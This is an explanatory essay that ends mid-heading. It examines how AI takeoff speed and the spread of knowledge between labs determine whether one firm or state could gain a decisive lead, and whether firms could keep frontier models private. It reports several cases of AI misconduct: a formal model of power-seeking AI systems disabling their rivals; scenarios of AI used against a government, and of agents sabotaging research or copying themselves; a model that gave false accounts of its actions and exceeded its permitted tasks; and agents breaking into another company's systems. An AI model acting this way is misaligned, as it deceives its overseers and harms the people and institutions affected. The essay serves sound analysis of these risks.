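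Privately held technology can leak, but Kokotajlo sees no reason for leaks to speed up 10 or 100 times along with the technology. Spies would still have to work their way up through human organisations, and the Soviet Union got its own bomb four years after the United States despite having agents inside the Manhattan Project. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but it is much harder to stop technology leaving a whole economy than one laboratory. A project might also have to share its technology to raise money. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so a project could perhaps keep its technology private for about five years before it had to sell anything.

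In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One of them has a year's lead, which leaks and spying reduce to six months. He values those six months at 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster by then. If it were only 10 to 100 times faster, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years he thinks necessary.

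A bigger difficulty with the analogy is that Germany in 1939 had a modern army, modern factories and a population that could run both, while a company three years ahead in AI would be based in a country whose ports, power stations and armed forces were no more advanced than anyone else's. The analogy fits a state project better, and it fits best if the state has already put its AI to work throughout the economy.

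Christiano also thought that hoarding would become more expensive. In an economy growing as fast as the argument supposes, a company that refused to sell would soon be much poorer than companies that sold, and its investors would be poorer too. Kokotajlo accepted much of this for private firms. He answered that a government could tax the whole booming economy and put the revenue into a project that hoarded everything, so the project's budget would grow with the economy.

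### The mistake about leads

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a flaw that none of his critics had caught. He explained it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) in January 2021, and recommended against including the original post in a collection of the best writing of 2019.

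Suppose a field produces 10 useful ideas a month and the leader is hoarding 40 that its follower lacks, which puts the follower four months behind. If the field then speeds up to 100 ideas a month, the same 40 ideas give the leader only a 12-day lead. To stay four months ahead, the leader would have to hoard 400. He was right in his original model that the hoard tends to grow, but he gave no reason to think it would grow that fast.

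He explains it with two identical cars that accelerate down a slip road on to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches any given point three seconds after the first. This represents two projects that each make all of their own progress, as in the top row of the table above. But if the leader makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public work, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind blowing equally on both cars. The distance between the cars then grows a little, while the time between them shrinks a lot.

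Kokotajlo had argued that a project needs a shorter lead as progress speeds up. The review's correction is that the project's existing lead shrinks too, for the same reason. If a three-year lead was too short when a project needed thirty years, then a lead that has shrunk to about four months will be too short when it needs three years. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is, according to the review, almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

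This overturned Kokotajlo's argument, but he still thought a slow takeoff could produce one winner. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough to give it a decisive advantage. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, which probably made such an advantage more likely than in earlier periods. He had also come to think that he and Christiano had been picturing different things. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and be able to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo had imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, helped by its technology, rather than going to war with the United States.

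So the outcome depends on how much of the acceleration comes from inside the project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, holds that a small initial lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research, since chips and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude. In Kokotajlo's terms, automation would give a project that mostly rides the wind a powerful engine of its own. That would stop its lead from shrinking but wouldn't necessarily lengthen it, because a rival four months behind may automate its own research four months later. But even a constant four-month lead, the top row of the table, is a sixteenfold gap.

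### The polarity problem

*The polarity problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tries to state the question formally: will one AI system that pursues power for itself end up shaping the future, or will several? The paper treats these systems as the contestants, in place of the firms or states that built them.

In the simplest version there are two. Each goes through a takeoff, after which it can plan an attack or a defence, and the second begins its takeoff some time after the first. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not yet completed its defence and does nothing to one that has. The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag plus its own takeoff time plus its defence time. If both takeoffs take equally long, that length cancels out, and the leader wins whenever

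attack time < lag + defence time

If, for example, the follower lags the leader by 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, then the follower is ready 18 days after the leader's takeoff ends, well before the attack comes. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack comes long before the follower can start its defence. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the times vary a little around these values, a single winner emerges about 0.3% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

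The leader can win, however small its lead, if it can attack faster than others can defend. The paper tentatively suggests that this is likely in cyber conflict, at least when both sides have invested little, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. With much more investment, the defender may find and close nearly all the holes, and the advantage may shift to defence.

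In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, takeoff time cancels out. They also dispute Bostrom's claim that a takeoff which starts slowly and then speeds up favours the leader, because the shape of the takeoff changes none of the three times that matter in their model. Much of this follows from their assumption that an attack succeeds or fails on timing alone, no matter how much stronger the attacker is. They acknowledge that the shape would matter again if strength affected the chance of success.

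The model also assumes that the follower cannot defend itself until its takeoff is over. Suppose a takeoff lasts twenty years, the follower is six months behind, and an attack takes five months. In the model, the leader is certain to win, even though its rival is more than 97% of the way through its own takeoff. A real rival would have started on its defences long before, and a nuclear-armed state would have had its deterrent ready before either takeoff began. So the paper shows that speed doesn't matter when lag, attack time and defence time are all fixed, but in practice speed would help determine all three.

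Later versions of the model add uncertainty, which makes a single winner less likely. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because the real leader may strike while the system is preparing its own attack. Having more rivals also makes victory harder. The leader has to beat the lag and defence time of every rival, and each attack takes longer because its resources are spread over several attacks.

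### How long might a takeoff last?

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) gives probabilities for how long a takeoff would last if AGI arrives by 2100. Davidson measures the takeoff from when AI can readily do 20% of the relevant work to when it can do all of it.

| Length of takeoff | Cognitive work across the economy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
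| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The economy-wide takeoff is shorter because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would have sped up. The research column is more useful for judging a race between projects. It shows about a 60% chance of a takeoff lasting one to ten years, roughly the moderate range, where the length of the takeoff alone doesn't decide how many winners there are. These are one forecaster's judgements from several years ago, and he called the figure for under three months especially shaky.

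Forecasts of this kind are hard to compare because they measure takeoff differently. Someone who calls a fairly weak system AGI starts counting early and gets a long takeoff. Christiano's definition depends on world economic growth, so withholding the technology can be enough to make a slow takeoff count as fast. A project that went from useful research assistants to superintelligence in three years, and sold almost nothing on the way, might leave the world economy growing at its usual pace until the end. That takeoff would be fast by his definition, although three years is a long time in a race.

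### Speed and diffusion together

The table below assumes a doubling time of one month for a fast takeoff and twelve months for a slow one. Every case starts with a four-month lead. "Slow" is used in Christiano's sense, to mean a few years of very rapid change. The changes in the lead are illustrative.

| | Strong diffusion | Weak diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | The lead falls to about 10 days and the gap is 1.26 times. Several winners are possible, if they have the hardware. | The lead stays at 4 months and the gap is 16 times. One winner is likely. |
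| **Slow takeoff** | The lead falls to 2 months and the gap is 1.12 times. Several competitors are likely. | The lead grows to 24 months and the gap is 4 times. One winner is possible, if it can hoard for years. |

Kokotajlo was trying to establish the case of a slow takeoff with weak diffusion, where little of the leader's progress spreads to rivals. This case depends most on who leads. A state could fund years of keeping its advances private more easily than a firm could, and so could an alliance if its members kept the secret.

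A fast takeoff with strong diffusion is the hardest of the four cases to bring about. Hiring a rival's engineers takes months, and so does publishing a method and having others reproduce it. If a takeoff lasts five years, followers who get each improvement six months late can stay close behind. If it lasts three months, the same delay means that improvements reach them only after the takeoff has ended. The only followers who keep up are then those who can steal the weights within days and already own the computers to run them.

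## How long do leads in AI last now?

Leads among the best AI models now last weeks or months. In tests from 2026, the best Chinese models mostly trailed the best American ones by four to eight months, and the gaps between the top American developers were often shorter. These tests compare released models, so they are weaker evidence about unreleased ones.

### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In July 2026 it published how long each model had held the highest score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks,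 and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

Firms can stay in front for longer than that, because the next leading model often comes from the same firm. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 overtook it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. In 2025, its o3-pro led for 58 days, and then GPT-5 led for 61. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant rises counted.

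Whether one developer could keep superintelligence to itself depends more on how long rivals take to match its model than on how long that model stays on top. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 show roughly when other developers reached that level.

| Developer | First model to pass GPT-5's score | Release date | Days after GPT-5 |
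|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) | 5 February 2026 | 182 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (155.1) | 8 April 2026 | 244 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 20 April 2026 | 256 |

Google took just over three months to catch up with GPT-5, and Meta took eight. The first Chinese developer caught up 12 days after Meta. These dates are approximate because the scores are uncertain. GPT-5's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 146 to 158, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within about 0.1 points of GPT-5's estimated score after 109 days.

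A private firm trying to reach superintelligence alone would have to stay ahead of its first follower, which for OpenAI was Google. A state that had already combined its country's developers would only have to stay ahead of the first foreign follower. On these dates, an American state project's lead would have lasted about five months longer than OpenAI's.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, meaning customers can use but not download them. Studies of the gap between open and closed models therefore compare many of the same systems as studies of the gap between China and the United States.

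Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Their test is lenient. They recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. If it had to have the higher score outright, the gap would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a three-month gap.

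The gap can be wider on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2026 test in which models reasoned about furniture assembly from 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Epoch AI found that between 2023 and about the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

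In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

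DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on publicly available problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics competition. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern more widely, and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test. But private tests may also be biased, because their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should.

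Followers have been closer in cyber attacks, at least on some tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

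AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models had gained ground. But the closed models they matched were all older than Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

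A later test suggests that those jumps were hard to match. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI jointly tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get towards turning 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but finished well behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76%.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026) reported the smallest American lead on record. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. That percentage can't be converted into months, because when every strong model gets most of the questions right, their scores bunch together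 even if the models differ a great deal on harder work.

The newest estimates suggest that the American lead over China is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article says the gap has probably grown since then and could reach nine months. The nine-month figure is a guess that assumes American developers manage to stop others from copying their models' outputs. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of that difference.

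None of this shows how large a lead is enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks many of them overrate China's progress because they mistake official ambitions and raw resources for working AI.

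### What tests of released models miss

Edwards and Emberson warn that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. The gap between released models can therefore differ from the gap between the best models that each side has. How much it differs depends on how long each side waits before a release:

true lead = lead between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

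The gap between public releases can differ from the true lead, because developers may keep new systems in-house for different lengths of time, and outsiders rarely know how long. Suppose a follower releases a comparable model seven months after the leader. If the leader kept its model in-house for four months and the follower for one, the true lead is ten months. If the delays are reversed, it is four months. The first case seems more likely, because a leader with dangerous or valuable systems has more reason to wait, and a follower trying to win users has more reason to hurry.

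Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Yet Epoch AI's July data listed an early version of Mythos without a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the ranking, which GPT-5.5 Pro led, left out a system that was already in use.

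### How a lead leaks

Once one developer shows that an approach works, its rivals can stop spending money on approaches that look worse. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. A little over five months later, in May 2025, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scored within a point of o1 in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights, which gave the capability to developers who hadn't worked out how to build it themselves. The scores don't show how much DeepSeek owed to o1's example and how much to its own ideas.

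A more direct way to catch up is distillation, in which the follower becomes a customer, sends the leader's model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This training works better when the answers include the step-by-step reasoning of the leader's model, so developers have begun to obscure that reasoning.

Many people believe that Chinese developers have caught up through distillation, but there is no agreed case of one doing so. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such restrictions. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at cyber attacks. That would make sense if Kimi K3 had copied models whose most dangerous skills are blocked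 for customers.

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. The follower can't begin until it has access to the leader's model, and by the time its own model is ready, the leader may have a newer one. If the leader doesn't sell access to its models, rivals can't distil them.

Staff carry methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. A departing researcher can't easily take a model's weights or computing hardware, but may well remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of work.

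Researchers carry less knowledge from the United States to China than the famous examples suggest. Qian names two returnees, Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones offer, and their researchers have less freedom to try out ideas because computing power is short. Qian concludes that returning researchers could not change much during a short slowdown. The figures cover only people who crossed a border, so they don't show how much American firms learn by hiring from one another.

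Theft of a model's weights would be the quickest way for a lead to leak. In the best-known public case, which was a leak rather than a theft by a competitor, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. LLaMA was not the strongest model of its time, and Meta had already given it to many people outside the company. The case shows how fast weights can spread once they are out, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal them from a firm that guards them.

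Finally, competitors often buy from the same suppliers. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips that they could not freely import by renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The American government has since tightened the rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

Data suppliers may also shorten leads. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. This stage needs specialised exercises, which Chinese labs still buy from others. A supplier that has learned from one customer which exercises work can make similar ones for the next, even if it never shares the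 originals.

### Is AI research by AI making leads longer?

If AI systems take over more of the research, the firm with the best system could speed up more than its rivals do. The most direct evidence that this is starting comes from the companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities.

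In an outside study for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. However, the study covers only one software project, and it doesn't measure progress in finding better ways to train models.

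A rough calculation helps explain how Claude could lead 26% of the work without doubling Anthropic's pace. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, half the work would have to take no time. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

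Even a speed-up of 1.35 times could lengthen a lead if only the leader had it. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead. In a year it would do research that would have taken 16.2 months at the old pace, while its rival did 12 months' worth, so its lead would grow to 10.2 months. But if the rival gets the same speed-up six months later, the lead stays at six months, as with Kokotajlo's two cars.

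The measured gaps don't yet show that internal tools are making leads grow. The gap between open and closed models grew from three months to four, while the gap in cyber attacks narrowed. Tom's Hardware attributes the wider gap of late 2026 mainly to restrictions on chips and distillation. A private lead could still be growing, though, because an advantage from internal tools would show up in these comparisons only after the leader released the models those tools helped build.

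AI systems also had clear limits in mid-2026. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do on its own, had models work for weeks at a time on rebuilding real programs from scratch, and the best one scored 56%. In another Epoch AI test, models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. A system running a research programme without people would need to learn from its own failed experiments. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

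Rivals can also buy much of the speed-up. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their coding systems, so a competitor's engineers can use tools nearly as good as the leader's own. The leader gains an edge only where its internal systems can do more than the products on sale. Followers with few staff might even benefit more than the leader. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Automated researchers could make up for some of that gap, but only if DeepSeek had the chips to run them and their experiments.

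## Could a firm keep its strongest AI to itself?

A firm can keep its strongest AI to itself for weeks or months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. Keeping it private for several years would be much harder, because the firm would have to pay for ever larger projects without selling its best product. But even a few months could matter a great deal if the AI speeds up the firm's own research.

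Every model goes through some internal deployment, if only while its developer tests it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) collects the few cases on public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept its voice generator, Voice Engine, internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

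In those years AI did little AI research. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and is mainly about what happens once AI does much more of this research.

### How a firm could pull ahead unseen

Stix and colleagues expect firms to hold systems back for longer as AI gets better at research. Researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a firm may gain more from using a system that can do their work than from selling it. A firm that expects the first AGI to win the whole market also has a reason not to sell its rivals the tools they need to catch up. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that a safe superintelligence will be its only product, so it will probably keep any systems it builds before then to itself.

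The report describes an intelligence explosion inside a single firm, where the best model prepares data, writes code and runs experiments for its successor. People check less and less of the work because checking slows the firm down.

A rough calculation by Stix and colleagues starts from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power for the same result. In the calculation, having AI do the research raises the improvement to ninefold a year. That doubles the rate of progress, because nine is three times three, and the firm makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate, but at triple the rate algorithms would improve 27-fold a year, and the same progress would take four months.

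Even the doubling would extend the firm's lead by a year in the first year if rivals stayed at the old pace. That is a large gain, since Google needed only about three months to match GPT-5. The gain would be much smaller if rivals automated their own research soon afterwards.

Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders might see none of this. Until now, big advances have usually required big hardware purchases. If better software alone can drive the loop, the firm needs no new data centre. That seems too strong, since software experiments also use chips, but a firm could take those chips from its customers. Its total power use would stay the same, and the only outward signs might be higher prices or tighter usage limits.

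The gains could then spread beyond research. AI workers can run day and night, and the firm can copy them at will, so it might enter one industry after another, like Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. Regulators usually write rules slowly, and a strike by human staff has little effect once the firm hardly needs them. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a small group eventually uses the system against an elected government.

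How far this could go depends partly on whether the system is open to everyone in the firm, a few teams, or only the chief executive and some trusted researchers. A smaller group makes leaks less likely, but leaves fewer people to object and fewer to put the system to work. Stix and colleagues admit that the public knows very little about how firms arrange this, so they describe a danger without estimating how likely it is.

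A model can be dangerous even while a firm keeps it private. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticises safety policies that concentrate on tests just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and the risk remains even if the firm stops using the model. Employees can misuse a system that nobody outside the firm knows about. AI agents with goals their makers did not intend could sabotage research or copy themselves to other computers.

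Two of these dangers would also end the firm's exclusive control of its AI. A thief would have the system too, and a firm whose agents had escaped would no longer control its own system. METR therefore wants firms to secure a model's weights before building anything more powerful, and to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also wants firms to be more open about unreleased models, although it grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

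### A closed takeoff month by month

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that happens in private. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its best models for AI research before it sells any that are as good. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-2. In the passage that Stix and colleagues quote, it is almost as good as the best human research engineers, but only as good as a 25th-percentile scientist at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing its dangers. It also wants the system for its own research, where Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress.

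In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March and sells the public a smaller version in July. By then, other American companies are releasing systems nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. AI 2027 therefore assumes a gap of about six months between the leader's private system and its competitors' public ones. When AI progress runs at three times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals eighteen months of ordinary progress. By September, Agent-4 is making a year's progress every week. The public first hears of it in October, when an insider leaks a memo.

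The fictional company OpenBrain stays ahead of its American rivals because none of them automates its research as early or as well. Real companies have been closer together. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2026 that AI was doing a substantial part of their research.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the rest of the scenario moved at that pace, the 21 months between publication and the decision to withhold Agent-2 would become about 32, putting the decision at the end of 2027. The grading covers only the early, least dramatic part of the scenario, so it doesn't show whether the part about secrecy is right.

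### What firms held back in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the case most like this scenario. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gathers what Anthropic published about the model's use. Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely during the later stages of its development. Staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average.

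Anthropic also announced the model's jump in cyber skill before releasing it. The partners using it to fix their software probably had it about two months before the public did, since AISI had seen the jump by April 2026 and the surge in reported flaws came in June.

OpenAI restricted access to several models. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that in late June the company offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first. Harvey (2026) asked in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* what part the government was playing in such decisions.

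GPT-6 Astra also came out in stages. OpenAI began giving it to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The company had rated the model "Critical" for cyber attacks, its highest level of concern, and the public version refuses advanced cyber-attack requests. OpenAI began rolling GPT-6 out to everyone on ChatGPT on 7 October.

Customers had to wait longer for a version that carries out such requests. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released that version on 5 November, about two months after Astra, and only to a small group of vetted customers. The company planned to add other approved security researchers over the following weeks.

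OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, fifty days after that announcement.

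In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had announced a result from the same model in September, so it had been using the model internally for at least several weeks. Mathematicians outside the company could read the manuscripts but couldn't use the model on their own problems.

### Safety or advantage?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as the reason for most of these restrictions. Whatever the motive, a restriction can give a firm an advantage if it keeps using the system itself. Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview while competitors had only weaker models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.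 Staff could therefore be using a model that is too risky to release to customers.

How a firm uses the results is better evidence of its motive. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. A firm seeking power could have kept them secret for its own use. According to CNA, OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers and proposed fixes. It also told Mozilla about 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

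OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of incidents, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A firm that withheld models mainly to get ahead would have kept training them. The pause was brief, though, and OpenAI knew it was under close scrutiny after its agents broke into another company's systems in July.

None of the known cases looks like a deliberate attempt at an exclusive singularity. But a firm making such an attempt would have good reason not to announce it, so the known cases are a biased sample.

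### What secrecy costs

How much a firm loses by withholding a model depends on what its rivals are selling. A firm that is six months ahead can hold back every model for six months and still offer a product as good as its rivals' best. Outsiders who compared the products would find them equally good. If the firm holds its models back for longer than that, its customers can get something better elsewhere.

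Suppose the firm earns 40 billion dollars a year from customers and spends 50 billion. Investors have to supply the other 10 billion. If the firm withholds its best model so long that half its customers leave, investors have to supply 30 billion a year, with fewer sales to reassure them.

Selling a weaker model reduces this cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after announcing that it would shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI advertised Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of its price. So a firm can withhold its strongest system and still have a new product to sell. But selling the weaker model gives away some of the firm's advantage, because customers can use it for AI research and competitors can train their own models on its answers.

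Large investors will also want to know what they are paying for. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and Anthropic was days from listing on the stock market, according to Bloomberg. A private company can show a hidden system to a few investors who promise to keep it secret. Once it lists, it has to publish accounts and answer to many more shareholders, which makes it harder to explain rising spending while its best product stays off the market.

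A firm with no outside users also learns less about its system, because customers try things its own engineers would not think of and their complaints show where the system fails. Stix and colleagues expect firms to find many flaws in internal systems only when something goes wrong. They also think firms have weaker reasons to make a system reliable when no customer will judge it. If that system is designing its successors, an undetected flaw could slow the research or spoil it.

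In return, the firm can do research with the chips that would have served customers. Rivals can't copy the answers of a model they can't use, and they may not learn that the method behind it works. For an ordinary product, these benefits probably wouldn't make up for years of lost sales. They could if the system greatly speeds up research, because each month of secrecy would then add more to the lead.

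The most plausible plan for a private firm is therefore partial secrecy. The firm sells its second-best system, keeps its best one for research, and delays releases longer only as the best system's lead over rivals grows. This works until a rival releases something better than the firm's public model. The firm must then either release a stronger system or find investors who will fund it while it waits.

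### What outsiders could still see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the power company knows how much electricity it supplies. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate the most computing a firm could be doing, but not what the computing is for. A data centre answering customers' questions looks much the same from above as one running automated researchers.

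Chip orders give earlier warning because a developer buys from a few suppliers, which have other customers and publish their own accounts. Outsiders can also compare a firm's spending with its sales. If its chip and power costs keep rising while it serves no more customers, it's probably using more of its computing power itself. But it could be doing so to train a large model for release, so this sign is ambiguous too.

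A firm that automates its research might also advertise fewer research jobs while buying more chips, though it could still need people for security, power supply and negotiations with governments. Fewer job advertisements could instead mean that a firm is short of money.

Departing staff can reveal what the best system can do and how much the firm relies on it, which outsiders can't learn by looking at the firm's buildings. California's law protects those who report dangers. But if the firm lets only a few people use the system, fewer people could talk about it. As AI does more of the work, even employees in the research department may not know how far it has got.

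### What the law makes a firm disclose

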